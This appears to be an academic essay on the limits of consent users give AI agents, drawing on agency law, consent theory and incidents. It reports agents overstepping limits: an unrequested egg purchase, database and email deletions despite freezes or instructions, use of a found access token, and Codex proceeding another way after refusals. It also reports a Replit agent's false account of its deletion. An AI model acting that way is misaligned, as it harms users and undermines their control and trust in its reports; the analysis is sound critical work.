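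Kolt describes a user who tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million within a few months on a retail website. The user doesn't specify which website to use, what to sell or how to find customers, perhaps because she can't foresee what will work. Kolt argues that an AI agent, like a human one, has to interpret such instructions and use discretion. Simple rules such as avoiding illegal conduct will help but won't be enough. Kolt also suggests training AI agents to be uncertain about what their users want, so that they are more likely to ask.

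Desai and Riedl, a law professor and a computer scientist, use agency law to describe the harms that engineers should prevent, rather than applying it to software directly. Older software agents, such as robot vacuum cleaners, worked within fixed constraints. An agent based on a language model can produce any possible sentence, and some linguists argue that nobody could enumerate those. In a hypothetical example, an AI agent asked to order supplies for a Japanese cheesecake buys a plane ticket to Japan. The ticket might help it get the ingredients, but no reasonable person would think the user wanted one.

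An AI agent's authority can have limits even though its actions can't be listed. Nobody could list everything Tom might say or do in Ruth's name either. But Tom can usually tell what she would want, and it is less clear that an AI agent can.

Cheong, Hua and colleagues object in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* that the law of agency assumes someone who can recognise the limits of his knowledge, choose to consult the principal and answer for his mistakes. They cite tests in which AI models often missed instructions, especially in long or complicated tasks. In one 2025 test, reasoning models scored below 25 per cent at following instructions about how to reason. Newer models may well do better. A more basic problem is that an AI agent can't reliably tell its user's instructions from other text it reads. Only the principal can give authority, and Tom would not obey a stranger's letter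 just because he found it in Ruth's post.

The Restatement's rule depends partly on what the agent knows, which Kolt points out is also unclear for an AI agent. Suppose a user tells an AI agent in March that "cheap" means under $50, and by October the software no longer has access to that conversation. A human assistant who forgot would probably still have to follow her definition. For software, one could ask what a reasonable person with the same information would have understood. That would keep the test without requiring the software to believe anything, but someone would have to decide which information counts.

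Cheong and colleagues also argue that an AI agent has no caution of its own, so somebody has to supply it. A standard for judging the agent's conduct then becomes a specification that people must "anticipate and encode in advance". If this means that developers have to foresee every situation, then limits that don't depend on a list are impossible for AI agents. But a developer can train a system to ask when it is unsure without foreseeing each occasion, just as Ruth can tell Tom to ring her if in doubt. Developers would have to test whether the system does so reliably, and AI agents have already surprised their users often enough to make unreliability a serious worry.

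The objection that an AI agent can't answer for its mistakes is stronger. Under the Uniform Act, an agent who breaks the rules must restore what the principal's property has lost and repay any legal fees he took from it. An AI agent has no money, reputation or freedom to lose. This makes its limits harder to enforce, but it doesn't widen the user's permission. If Tom were bankrupt, that wouldn't mean Ruth had authorised him to give away her savings.

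However, the user does need to know whom she is releasing from a duty. Software presumably has no duty to stay out of her email, so when she gives it access, she must be releasing the people or companies behind it. Cheong and colleagues point out that one company may train the model, another may run it and a third may build the product around it. They suggest that legislators divide the responsibilities among these companies, as American law already does among investment advisers, brokers and the firms that hold clients' assets.

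## AI agents that did what their users had not expected

Few people give an AI agent a document as carefully written as Ruth's power of attorney. Most log it in to an account, type a request and pick a permission setting from a menu. The rights they waive depend a good deal on that setting. Coding agents, which write programs and run commands on a user's computer, have some of the most detailed settings and have caused some of the best-documented accidents.

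### Approvals, lists and standing permission

The most cautious setting makes the agent ask before each action. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, has a Manual mode in which it stops before most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network. It shows the user the command and waits for a yes or no.

A user who approves a command permits the agent to run it once. The patient who held out her arm permitted a type of action and let the nurse choose the moment and the syringe. An approved command leaves the agent almost nothing to choose, so this may be the most specific consent that people routinely give. But the user has approved a line of text, and she may not know what her computer will do when the command runs.

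The prompt often has an option not to ask again. If she picks it for a command that runs a program's tests, Claude Code saves a rule allowing that command in later sessions on the same project, according to Anthropic's documentation. She can also write her own rules about what the agent may do freely, what it must ask about and what it may not do. Like ordinary consent, these rules waive duties for types of action, but the software recognises the types by their wording. A rule against "git push", the usual command for sending code to a shared server, doesn't apply to the same command with an extra option in the middle. Someone who wrote that rule presumably wanted to keep her code off the server however the command was phrased, so the agent could comply with the rule and still do what she meant to exclude.

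OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes settings under which ChatGPT always asks, reads freely but asks before changing anything, or takes low-risk actions without asking. It gives examples of actions that may need more review, such as sending an email, deleting a file or buying something, but no complete list. A user who allows low-risk actions lets OpenAI decide which actions count as low-risk.

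Some settings stop an agent from asking for approval at all. ChatGPT offers "Allow all actions" for certain apps, and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has an approval policy called "never". Choosing these settings isn't blanket consent, because the user has still asked for something in particular. Someone who tells her builder not to ring her at work gives up the chance to correct him before he acts, but she hasn't said that he may knock down the garage.

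Since August 2026, most new Claude Code sessions have started in a setting between these, called auto mode. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains that a second AI model checks the agent's actions and blocks those that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. The user can lift many of these blocks by naming the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, and this approval normally covers that action once. This resembles the Uniform Act's requirement of an express grant.

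The documentation also distinguishes rules, which the program around the AI model enforces, from instructions, which only influence what the model tries to do. This distinction doesn't change what the user has permitted. If she types "don't delete anything", she has not consented to deletion, whether or not any software would prevent it.

### Thirty-one dollars for a dozen eggs

Operator was an early OpenAI agent that used a web browser for its user. In February 2025 the Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked it to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered". In his column, which the NZ Herald reprinted, he says he also logged it in to grocery delivery services, without thinking about the credit cards he had saved there.

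Operator found eggs for $5.99 on a site with a $20 minimum order. Fowler told it that it could add more eggs to check the final price, but it moved on to Instacart, and he walked away from his computer. A few minutes later, his credit card app notified him of a purchase. Operator had ordered a dozen eggs for $13.19, and the tip and fees brought the total to $31.43.

To reach the minimum order on the first site, Fowler would have needed four dozen eggs, costing $23.96 before any fees. But the main problem was that he hadn't asked Operator to buy anything, even at a bargain price.

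When Fowler logged the agent in to his accounts, he released OpenAI from a duty to keep its software out of them. On the intention account, he did not release it from the separate duty not to spend his money, because he never intended to permit a purchase. The same is true on the communication account, which also requires that intention.

On the evidential account, the evidence falls well short of supporting a purchase. The word "delivered" might suggest that Fowler wanted the eggs on his doorstep, but he had asked Operator only to find eggs, and had let it put some in a basket only to check a price. OpenAI had also announced, in a passage that Futurism quotes, that Operator should ask for approval before any significant action, "such as submitting an order". A user who knew this had no reason to add "but don't buy any". The agency-law test gives the same answer, because an agent doesn't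 need to buy eggs to find out what they cost.

OpenAI told Fowler that Operator had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards. So although Fowler hadn't drawn this limit, OpenAI had.

The case would be harder if he had written "get me some cheap eggs", because that would permit a purchase and leave open whether $31.43 counts as cheap. Most people would say it doesn't, but it is hard to say at what price between $6 and $31 the purchase would have exceeded his permission.

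### The deletion during a freeze

Jason Lemkin runs SaaStr, a community for people who start software businesses. In July 2025 he was building an app with Replit's coding agent by describing what he wanted in ordinary language. After nine days, the agent deleted the app's live database, which held 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles, according to SaaStr's account.

Lemkin had forbidden changes. Fortune (2025) reports that the project was under a "code and action freeze", and SFist (2025) reports that the agent had instructions to show all proposed changes before making them. SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters.

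The agent's statements about the incident are unreliable. It wrote that it had destroyed "months of work", although Lemkin had been building the app for nine days. It told him he couldn't restore the data, but he did. It also wrote that it had "panicked", which is poor evidence of what caused the deletion.

Lemkin hadn't permitted it under any of the three accounts of scope. He intended to allow no changes, he said so repeatedly, and nobody could have read his messages differently. His freeze covered actions as well as code, so it applied to the data even if a code freeze alone would cover only the program.

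What Lemkin had permitted before the freeze is less clear. Replit then used a single database for both testing and live data, a possibility that SaaStr says never occurred to them. If Lemkin had told the agent on the third day to clear out the test data, he would have agreed to the deletion as a removal of test data but not as a removal of live records. On Hurd's view, he would have to know about any feature that makes the act wrong without his consent, and destroying somebody's live records is clearly such a feature. The deletion would therefore have been outside his consent even without a freeze. The fault would then lie mostly with the product's design, because the agent would have done what he asked.

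Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would separate the two databases. SaaStr welcomed this but pointed out that users still had no way to enforce a freeze. Lemkin's warnings had only been instructions to an AI model, and no other safeguard prevented the agent from deleting the data.

### An inbox and a car-rental database

Summer Yue directs alignment research at Meta's AI laboratory, which is largely work on making AI systems do what people want. In February 2026 she connected an agent called OpenClaw to her main inbox. She told it to "suggest what you would archive or delete, don't action until I tell you to" (TechBriefly, 2026). The agent deleted more than 200 emails. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer.

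The same arrangement had worked for weeks on a smaller test inbox. Çıtak (2026), in *Meta head Summer Yue loses 200+ emails to rogue OpenClaw agent*, attributes the failure to compaction, in which software shortens a conversation that has grown too long for the AI model to process. The shortened conversation no longer included the instruction to wait. These reports rest mainly on Yue's own posts and differ slightly. Çıtak's title says that Yue lost 200+ emails, while the AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* says in its headline that the agent "tried to" delete her emails.

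Yue's permission did not expand when the software lost her message. This is a problem for the evidential account if the evidence is only what the agent can still access, because her consent could then expand each time the software shortened the conversation. A defender can avoid this by counting everything she told the agent as evidence. That seems right, but it supports Ichikawa's view that consent is distinct from the evidence for it.

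It is also harder to say who wronged Yue than who wronged Fowler. OpenAI ran Operator and accepted the failure as its own. If Yue ran OpenClaw herself, on her own computer, it may be most like a faulty tool. She would have a complaint against its developers only if they owed her a duty to make it safer or to warn her.

In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms. The company's founder, Crane, says in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and that the deletion took nine seconds. The same request deleted the backups that PocketOS kept with its cloud provider, Railway. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the service was down for 30 hours.

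According to a post on bubbles.town, an AI agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when it had a problem with its login details. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume, using an access token (a kind of password for software) that it found in an unrelated file. Someone had created the token for managing web addresses, but it also worked for deleting live data. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* adds that the owners hadn't realised the token could do this, and that they eventually got the data back. It also warns that some of the details come from the chatbot.

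TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that Crane blamed the surrounding systems more than the AI model, because Railway had carried out the deletion without asking for confirmation. Railway's design doesn't affect what Crane permitted, though he may be right about what would have prevented the deletion. Similarly, a neighbour who comes in to water the plants and finds the car keys is able to drive the car but doesn't have permission to. Crane's customers also had their bookings in the database, and he could not have waived any rights they had against losing them, because those rights belonged to the customers.

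### How software practitioners decide

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, October 2026) provides the most detailed recent evidence about how people give these permissions. The researchers interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents, then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. The participants were volunteers, found partly through the researchers' own contacts and social media, and they described their own behaviour, so the percentages may not hold for programmers in general.

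The participants' willingness to grant an agent's request depended on its scope. Nearly all (98.1 per cent) were more willing to let an agent read something than to grant other requests, and 81.3 per cent were more willing when the access had clear bounds. About two-thirds were less willing if a request didn't fit the task, and 61.7 per cent said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data.

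Clear bounds on access didn't always keep the agent to its task. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace but asked it to change only one project, and it changed others too. Salerno and colleagues conclude that permission systems should distinguish what an agent is allowed to do from what the user intended. On the waiver model, what the interviewee permitted is much closer to what she intended than to what the system allowed. She opened the workspace so that the agent could do a job, as Ruth gave Tom her keys so that he could let the plumber in.

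Another interviewee turned down several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and continued another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach respected those refusals. A refusal can be ambiguous too. Someone who won't let an agent read her password file may object to that one step, or to any solution that needs her passwords. Her refusal waives nothing and leaves the agent's duties unchanged, but it is evidence of how she would want the agent to understand her original request. That request probably doesn't cover a method that gets around her objection.

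Reversibility also mattered. In the survey, 69.2 per cent were less likely to allow deletion and 23.4 per cent said they never would, but interviewees worried less if they could restore what they lost, and one relied on backups for this reason. The evidential account can explain their attitude because, on that account, less evidence of consent is needed when a mistake would do less harm. A vague request might reasonably be enough for an agent to tidy away a file that the user can retrieve with one click. But being able to undo an action doesn't make it permitted. The deletion broke Lemkin's freeze even though he got his data back.

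The survey also found a good deal of fatigue with permission requests. Only 47.7 per cent of respondents said they read them carefully, a third skimmed them, and a fifth approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. "There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests," one interviewee said.

### Whether a habitual yes waives anything

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of individual permission prompts. Its earlier figure, in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, was 93 per cent. These rates alone are little evidence that users approve carelessly, because most requests are harmless. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's automated reviewer for Codex, which presumably doesn't approve requests out of boredom, approves about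 99 per cent of those it reviews.

Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replaced one approval prompt in each session with one for a plainly dangerous command, which was never run. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. About 17 per cent caught it when it appeared early in a session, but only about 5 per cent did after fifty or more prompts. The testers had nothing of their own at stake, so people guarding their own files might do better. Anthropic was also making a case for auto mode, which blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. Still, the drop during a session is what one would expect if people stop reading the prompts.

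Users do reject other things, including 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presents for whole tasks. This may be because plans are easier to judge than lines of code, or because they come up less often.

Suppose a programmer has approved sixty harmless commands this afternoon. She approves the next one without reading it, and it deletes her photographs.

The user is a little like Ellen, who signed the trial form without reading it. Unlike someone who thinks the form is a parking receipt, she knows that she is allowing the agent to do something, but she assumes that it is another step in the work she asked for. On the intention account, she permits only such a step, so she hasn't permitted the deletion. She hasn't permitted it on the communication account either, because she never took in what the agent was asking.

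The evidential account seems less favourable to her, because clicking "yes" under a displayed command is usually excellent evidence of consent. But it is much weaker evidence for a company that knows how few people notice a dangerous command after fifty prompts. A developer who has measured this inattention and still treats every click as a considered decision is in much the same position as Dr Singh, who knew that many of her patients would misunderstand her trial.

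An approval is weaker evidence of consent when the user has faced many similar prompts, and the developer is largely responsible for how many there are and how alike they look. Users still can't disown every approval just by saying they hadn't read it. Someone who ignores a single clear question about deleting her photographs doesn't have the excuse of repeated prompts. Even the tired programmer may share the blame for her loss, since she could have read the command, but that doesn't mean she consented to it.

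So a habitual yes probably waives the duties that stand in the way of routine steps in the task, but it doesn't seem to waive much more. Sixty such approvals don't add up to a standing permission either. As Salerno and colleagues point out, repeated approval may reflect tiredness or a deadline, so a system that learned the user's preferences from it could easily learn the wrong ones.

### Limits nobody drew and limits the system crossed

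Fowler said nothing about buying, while Lemkin expressly ruled out what his agent did. When a user hasn't mentioned an act, it may be hard to tell whether they permitted it, though it was easy in the case of the eggs. Anthropic describes a user who asked Claude Code to "clean up old branches" (branches are versions of a program that people work on separately). Claude Code deleted branches from a remote server, although the user may have meant only those on his own computer. Programmers could reasonably disagree about what his request covered.

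Separate permissions can also combine in a way that nobody considered. ITPro's *What happens to consent when the keys are handed to machines?* gives the example of an agent that is allowed to read a firm's customer records and write to its marketing system. If the agent copies the records into the marketing system, it uses each permission as granted but puts the customers' data to a new use. The firm can't settle whether that use is allowed just by deciding what it meant by the permissions, because some of the rights involved belong to the customers.

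*Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of thirty experts in March 2026. It argues that without explicit boundaries on what an agent may do, organisations can't identify deviations or attribute fault. This is too strong as a general claim, because Fowler set no explicit boundary against purchases and it was still obvious that Operator had gone too far. On the waiver model, a user doesn't have to forbid things, because the duties stay in place until she waives them. But the claim is fair about the branches, where it is unclear whether the user waived the duty.

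AI models also make mistakes about what a user has consented to. Anthropic tested the checks in Claude Code's auto mode on 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user authorised, and the checks let 17 per cent of them through. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checking model had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as consent to the action. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to a program) hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the shared copy's history.

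Lemkin and Yue had a different problem. Their instructions were clear, and repeating them would hardly have helped. They needed a system that reliably stayed within the limits they had already set.

An agent's unreliability can still affect consent. A user may hand over her inbox only because she believes the agent will wait for her approval. If the company knows that the agent may not wait and hides this, the company is like the researcher who hid risk C, and the user's permission to enter the inbox may itself be invalid. Some companies do warn users. OpenAI tells them that the safeguards on its ChatGPT agent don't eliminate all risks. Anthropic warns in its documentation that auto mode can lose track of a limit stated in conversation if the software shortens the conversation. Çıtak describes this kind of failure in Yue's case.

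A warning doesn't change the limits of consent. A woman who lends her flat to a careless friend and asks him not to smoke there accepts some risk that he will, but she hasn't given him permission to do it.

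## Setting limits when the possible actions cannot be listed

Fowler and Lemkin could easily say what their agents had done wrong, because buying things and deleting records are familiar acts. Some writers think AI creates a deeper problem for consent than agents ignoring clear limits. If nobody can know what a system will do, a user who clicks "I agree" can't know what she is agreeing to.

Some AI products can change how they work after a user accepts the terms, so when she accepts, she can't know what she is agreeing to for the future. Steinberg (2024), in *AI, Radical Ignorance, and the Institutional Approach to Consent*, calls this radical ignorance and concludes that informed consent to such products is impossible, though consent to them may still be valid.

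Pistilli and Trevelin (2025), in *Can AI be Consentful?*, describe a similar difficulty for people whose data companies use to train AI. A voice actor lets a company use his recordings for a system that narrates audiobooks. The system could also imitate him endorsing a politician, giving financial advice or spreading hate speech. Nobody could tell him beforehand everything the system might say in his voice, which Pistilli and Trevelin call the scope problem.

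### The argument against limited waivers

Neither work is mainly about people who use AI agents, but together they suggest an argument that such people can't give a limited waiver:

1. A person permits an action only if she knows what she is permitting.
2. She knows what she is permitting only if she can foresee the particular actions involved.
3. Nobody can foresee the particular actions of an AI agent, because there are too many possibilities and the system may change.

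If all of this is true, users don't permit anything their agents do. We could avoid that result by no longer requiring knowledge and saying that a user permits whatever the agent does. But then her permission would have no limits, so Fowler, for example, would have agreed to pay $31.43 for eggs.

An AI agent's possible actions cannot be listed, but neither can those of a nurse, a house guest or anyone who borrows a car. On the waiver model, a person permits types of action, as in the blood test example, so she does not have to foresee particular actions. A type can include endless actions and still exclude most of what someone might do.

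Dougherty describes a patient who is wrong about what his doctor will do. A nurse explains that the doctor will put a tube down the patient's throat and take cells from his stomach lining. The patient thinks the nurse is confused, because last time the tube carried a camera, but he says he is happy to consent to either. The nurse is right, and the patient has clearly permitted a biopsy that he didn't believe would happen. He needed only to have the idea of a biopsy and say that he would allow one, not to predict that the doctor would do one.

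The voice actor's case also fits this account. His consent covers any number of audiobooks, including ones nobody has written yet, but no political endorsements. Pistilli and Trevelin themselves say that the endorsement has nothing to do with what he agreed to, so his consent must have a limit. But he lacks a good way to enforce it. They point out that it is very hard to remove the influence of one person's data from a trained model, so he may be unable to take his voice back even if the company breaks its word.

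### Ten trillion sequences

Suppose an agent has 20 operations, such as searching the web, paying, sending a message and accepting a website's terms, and carries out ten in a row. If it can repeat operations, there are 20^10 possible sequences, or about 10 trillion. Reading them all at one per second would take roughly 324,000 years.

Nora wants a desk chair. She tells the agent it may spend up to $200 from one account by Friday and must not send any messages. The ban on messages leaves 19 operations for each of the ten steps, or 19^10 (about 6.1 trillion) possible sequences. It excludes some 4 trillion sequences, about 40 per cent of the total, without anyone having to examine them. Software can check her other limits as the agent works, using details such as prices and dates. A sequence that breaks any of these limits is outside her permission, however unexpected the rest of it is.

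On Thursday the agent finds a chair for $140. The shop's website requires customers to accept its terms, which include an arbitration clause, before they pay. The agent accepts the terms and buys the chair. Accepting them cost nothing, but Nora may have given up her right to sue if the chair collapses under her. This is a large gap in her instructions, since about 2.6 trillion of the 6.1 trillion remaining sequences include accepting terms at least once.

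Nora might object that she never authorised it. Under the law of agency, whether she did would depend on what the agent could reasonably believe she wanted, and courts have reached different answers in different circumstances. The terms printed on packs of shingles bound the homeowners, but a lawyer who signed his client's hospital admission form had no authority to accept arbitration for her. Nora's instructions don't help decide the question because they don't mention her legal rights.

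### What a limit can refer to

She could have limited the agent in other ways, and each has its own weakness.

| What Nora limits | Her instruction | What it does well | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts | Send no messages | Software can check it easily | The agent fills in a shop's contact form |
| Purpose | Do only what helps to buy a chair | Allows useful steps she hasn't thought of | The agent gives a shop her address book in return for a discount |
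| Effects | Spend no more than $200 | Applies however the agent spends the money | Costs that nobody measures or that come later, such as a free trial that renews |
| Time | Finish by Friday | Ends the permission without a further decision | One act on Thursday can bind her for years |
| Rights | Don't give up my right to sue | Applies however the agent might give it up | A rude but lawful review in her name |

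Engineers already use most of these limits. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), "scoped" delegation restricts an agent's resources and operations, the details of each operation, its time and purpose, and whether it may pass the task on. The definition doesn't mention the user's rights. One likely reason is that rights are hard to build into software. The right to sue, for example, isn't a resource that software can lock, as a bank account is. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) observes that it is difficult to constrain everything an agent could do, and easier to constrain which resources it can reach.

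Setting limits in terms of rights is still useful because it rules out the arbitration clause whether the agent would accept it by ticking a box, opening a package or continuing to use a website. If Nora tells the agent not to give up any of her legal rights, she doesn't need to know that such clauses exist.

Taken literally, though, that instruction would stop the agent from buying anything, because paying $140 gives up her claim to $140 from the bank. She presumably means rights that it doesn't have to give up to get a chair. But if the shop won't sell to anyone who refuses arbitration, it is unclear whether accepting the clause counts as necessary, because another shop might sell a chair without it. The agent should look for another shop, and ask her if there isn't one. A limit on rights therefore works best as a rule about when to ask, much like the express grants in a power of attorney.

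### Consenting to a surprise

Nora can state all of these limits using ideas she already has. But an agent might do something she has never imagined, and it is less clear whether she can permit that.

Dougherty's case of the surprise, in which Cameron lets Taylor do something to him without knowing what it will be, raises this problem. Philosophers have generally agreed that a person must have at least a basic grasp of an act to consent to it. Dougherty considers two reasons for this. First, if people give consent intentionally, they have to know what they are permitting. Second, if someone has no idea of an act, it is hard to see what could direct her consent at that act rather than another.

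Cameron seems to be consenting intentionally to whatever Taylor then does, although he has almost no idea what it will be. If knowing that the act will be a surprise counts as understanding it, the requirement to understand the act is very easy to meet.

A defender of the requirement can reply that Cameron has a rough idea of what surprises involve. He might expect a bucket of water or a kiss on the cheek, and he permits anything roughly like these, which is why he could complain about a punch.

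The reply doesn't work if the surprise is a wholly new experience, as when Taylor strokes the tendon that makes Cameron's fingers curl up. This can't belong to any kind of act Cameron had in mind, yet he seems to have consented to it. The defender can insist that he didn't, and that Taylor may do it because Cameron wants a new experience. Normally, people have to ask before touching someone, even someone who wants to be touched. But if Cameron can't consent to something he can't conceive of, Taylor can only go by what Cameron wants.

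Dougherty leans towards the defender but calls the debate "delicately balanced" and sees no straightforward way to settle it. This is partly because both sides agree that Taylor may stroke the tendon, so the example doesn't show which explanation is correct. The defender has to make a special exception for people's wishes, which seems a little convenient. The critic avoids the exception, but has to explain, without appealing to what Cameron had in mind, why his consent covers the tendon and not the punch.

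The answer matters much less for AI agents. Dougherty notes that someone who agrees to a surprise also waives her right to be told what it is. Describing the surprise would spoil it. But an agent that discovers a strange new way to get a chair cheaply can describe it to Nora without spoiling anything. She can then conceive of the act and decide whether to allow it. So the agent can't justify going ahead by saying that it had to guess what she wanted.

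Cameron could also have said, "All right, but nothing that hurts." He knows what pain is, so this would exclude even painful acts he could never have imagined. A limit on effects or rights can likewise exclude acts that nobody has thought of. It is harder to say what someone permits when she states only what she excludes.

### Acts that no norm covers yet

Sometimes people all understand an act but disagree about whether it wrongs anyone. Pistilli and Trevelin retell a well-known story about the American retailer Target, whose algorithm used purchases such as unscented products, vitamins and cotton balls to identify pregnant customers. A father complained that his teenage daughter was getting advertisements for baby products, and later learned she was pregnant.

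The daughter may have had no objection to Target's recording what she bought. It is less clear whether Target also owed her a duty not to draw conclusions from her purchases. If it did, she didn't waive that duty by shopping there. If it didn't, she had nothing to waive, so the limits of her consent give her no grounds for complaint.

Suppose Nora's agent reads her messages to find out how high her desk is, and works out from them that she is looking for a new job. Nora clearly has a right to keep the company out of her messages, so she can let it in on the condition that it uses them only to find the height of the desk. She can do this without settling whether people have a general right against such inferences. The patient with a phobia of Scottish things could have restricted the nurse in the same way. But the condition binds only those whom Nora lets in, not a company that uses data bought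 elsewhere to infer that she is looking for a job.

### Harmless steps that add up

Nora later asks the agent to sell her sofa. She has given it permission to read her calendar, put her address in the advertisement, and list the days when buyers can't collect it. The agent does all three, and strangers can now learn from the advertisement when her house will be empty.

She permitted each step, but as O'Neill pointed out, consent to an act under one description doesn't automatically carry over to another description. Telling strangers when the house is empty is a different type of act from listing the days when a sofa isn't available. If the company behind the agent has a duty not to expose her to burglary in this way, she never released it from that duty. If it has no such duty, the advertisement may just be a bad result of her choices.

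*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes Bounded Agents, a system that records what an agent has done in a session and how much of its budget it has used, and rejects combinations of actions that the rules prohibit. This works well for anything software can add up. If Nora's agent tries to make ten purchases of $30 each, a budget of $200 stops it at the seventh, even though no single purchase exceeds the limit.

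It works less well for the sofa, because somebody has to say which combinations to prohibit. Just 20 operations can be combined into 190 pairs, 1,140 groups of three and 184,756 groups of ten, so listing them soon becomes impractical. Nora could instead name the result she wants to avoid, such as revealing when she is away, but software can't check that as simply as it adds up prices.

The problem gets worse when one agent hands part of a task to another. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns that an agent can misuse valid authority if context gets lost between steps, or that another component can use that authority for a purpose nobody approved. One partial remedy is a digital token that gives each later agent no more access than the one before it. This can keep an agent that advertises sofas out of Nora's bank account, but the agent could still use the access it has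 to publish something unwise.

### People who never agreed

Nora can waive only her own rights, but her messages contain her friends' secrets and her calendar shows where her colleagues will be. Jenkins and colleagues ask whose consent governs an agent's effects on bystanders who have never dealt with it.

In *The Axiom of Consent*, Farzulla (2026) holds that nobody should be bound by a commitment they didn't authorise, and that everyone with a stake in a decision has to agree to it. Farzulla also considers less demanding rules. Under one of them, the people who agree must together hold at least a given fraction of everyone's stakes.

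Suppose an agent wants to publish an album of holiday photographs. Nora has a stake of 6, and her two friends have a stake of 2 each. If Nora and one friend agree, they hold 80 per cent of the total stake. That would be enough under a rule requiring 75 per cent, but not under Farzulla's axiom, which requires unanimity.

The three-quarters rule seems wrong if the other friend has a right that nobody publish pictures of her, because Nora's larger stake doesn't entitle her to waive that right. Farzulla accepts that if some rights can't be traded away, decisions that violate them have to be excluded before counting anything. But requiring unanimity is too strict when no rights are involved. If the agent buys the last chair in a sale, the purchase affects another shopper who wanted the chair, but Nora doesn't need his agreement. It seems better to ask whose rights an act would infringe than whom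 it would affect.

A common safeguard is to make the agent check with its user before doing anything that affects other people. This gives Nora a chance to notice the problem, but her confirmation can't replace her friend's consent. *Overlaying Governance* includes a form of delegation that is valid only if several people approve. This form suits things those people share, such as a joint account, but it can't protect bystanders whom nobody has identified.

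### Systems that change after the user agrees

The company behind Nora's agent may replace the underlying AI model several times a year, which is the situation that worries Steinberg. The type-based account gives part of the answer, because a new model gets no new permissions. If Nora let the agent sort her mail in March, the October version is allowed to sort it but still not to answer it.

But a change can make her earlier permission lapse. *Consent in flux* discusses people who join a trial of a brain implant and agree that doctors will remove it at the end. They may agree validly and then come to experience the implant as part of themselves. The paper distinguishes whether their consent was valid when they gave it from whether it keeps its authority later. Farzulla says more generally that a decision can lose its authorisation after material changes to the stakes, the people involved,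 the information or the available options.

With an AI agent, the product usually changes rather than the person, but a similar distinction applies. Nora may have validly accepted a small risk that the agent would misfile her letters. If an update makes the agent far more likely to delete them, she no longer faces the risk she accepted, and the company ought to tell her.

Hugging Face's *Can AI Be Consentful?* proposes permissions that change with an AI system's capabilities, instead of a single "I agree". This would help when capabilities change a lot. But if companies asked for consent again after every update, people would probably stop reading the requests, as many already do with coding agents. A new request makes most sense when an update adds new types of action or significantly increases a risk.

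People also face radical ignorance in situations unrelated to AI, and some of them still seem able to consent. Steinberg's own solution is that consent can be valid without being perfectly informed, under certain institutional conditions that protect people's autonomy.

Biobank donors can't know which studies will use their blood, but a committee can check each study against what they agreed to, and they can withdraw. Similarly, an outside body could check whether an updated agent stays within the permissions its users gave, and the law could make it easy for users to leave. Consent would still matter even if the institution protected people this well, because they could refuse to take part and the institution would have no power to agree for them.

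The institutional reply deals with ignorance better than with missing limits. A committee can hold a company to a limit that users set, but it can't work out what the limit should be if they set none. If the terms allow "any use that improves the service", the committee has very little to enforce.

### Rules for delegation and for contracts

Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, propose rules for people who let AI agents use their online accounts. They mainly ask whether a platform, such as an online shop, may refuse such an agent. They think a user should have a right to delegate that is revocable and limited in scope, and that a platform shouldn't be able to refuse an agent that meets certified standards just because it is a machine.

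Permission would also be specific to a task. Nora's permission to compare chairs would not let an agent pay for one, and her permission to summarise messages would not let it send any. Zhang and Xu would require a separate confirmation for high-risk actions, including irreversibly transferring money, deleting important data, changing security settings and making "legally binding submissions".

That last category would cover the arbitration clause, which is a considerable advantage over Nora's instructions. But it would also cover nearly every other online purchase, since those involve accepting terms too. If Nora had to confirm each one, she might approve the clause without noticing it. The confirmation would be more useful if the agent told her that she was about to give up her right to sue.

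Revocation is also limited, because Nora can stop the agent from accepting more terms, but this won't release her from those it has already accepted.

Another option is to change contract law instead of the permissions. In *Disconsents*, Levinson and Pozen (2026) argue that American law has come to rely more on consent even as people have more reason to doubt it. They describe four ways lawmakers could respond, each of which could apply to Nora's arbitration clause.

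They could accept weaker consent by treating the agent's click as enough. This keeps contracts predictable, but binds Nora to terms she neither read nor thought about. Or they could rely less on consent, by banning unfair terms or by giving technology companies fiduciary duties, which are duties of loyalty like Tom's to Ruth. This protects people who can't foresee what they will be asked to accept, but it also takes away a choice from anyone who would gladly accept arbitration for a cheaper chair.

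Lawmakers could instead try to improve consent. European data protection law, for example, requires it to be specific, informed and easy to withdraw. Levinson and Pozen doubt that this achieves much, because disclosure often gives people too much information, too little or the wrong kind. They prefer to change the conditions in which people consent, such as by increasing competition or letting weaker parties bargain together. A consumers' group might get the clause removed for everybody by bargaining. But collective bargaining gives individuals less freedom to make their own deals, which Levinson and Pozen call a "consent–consent tradeoff".

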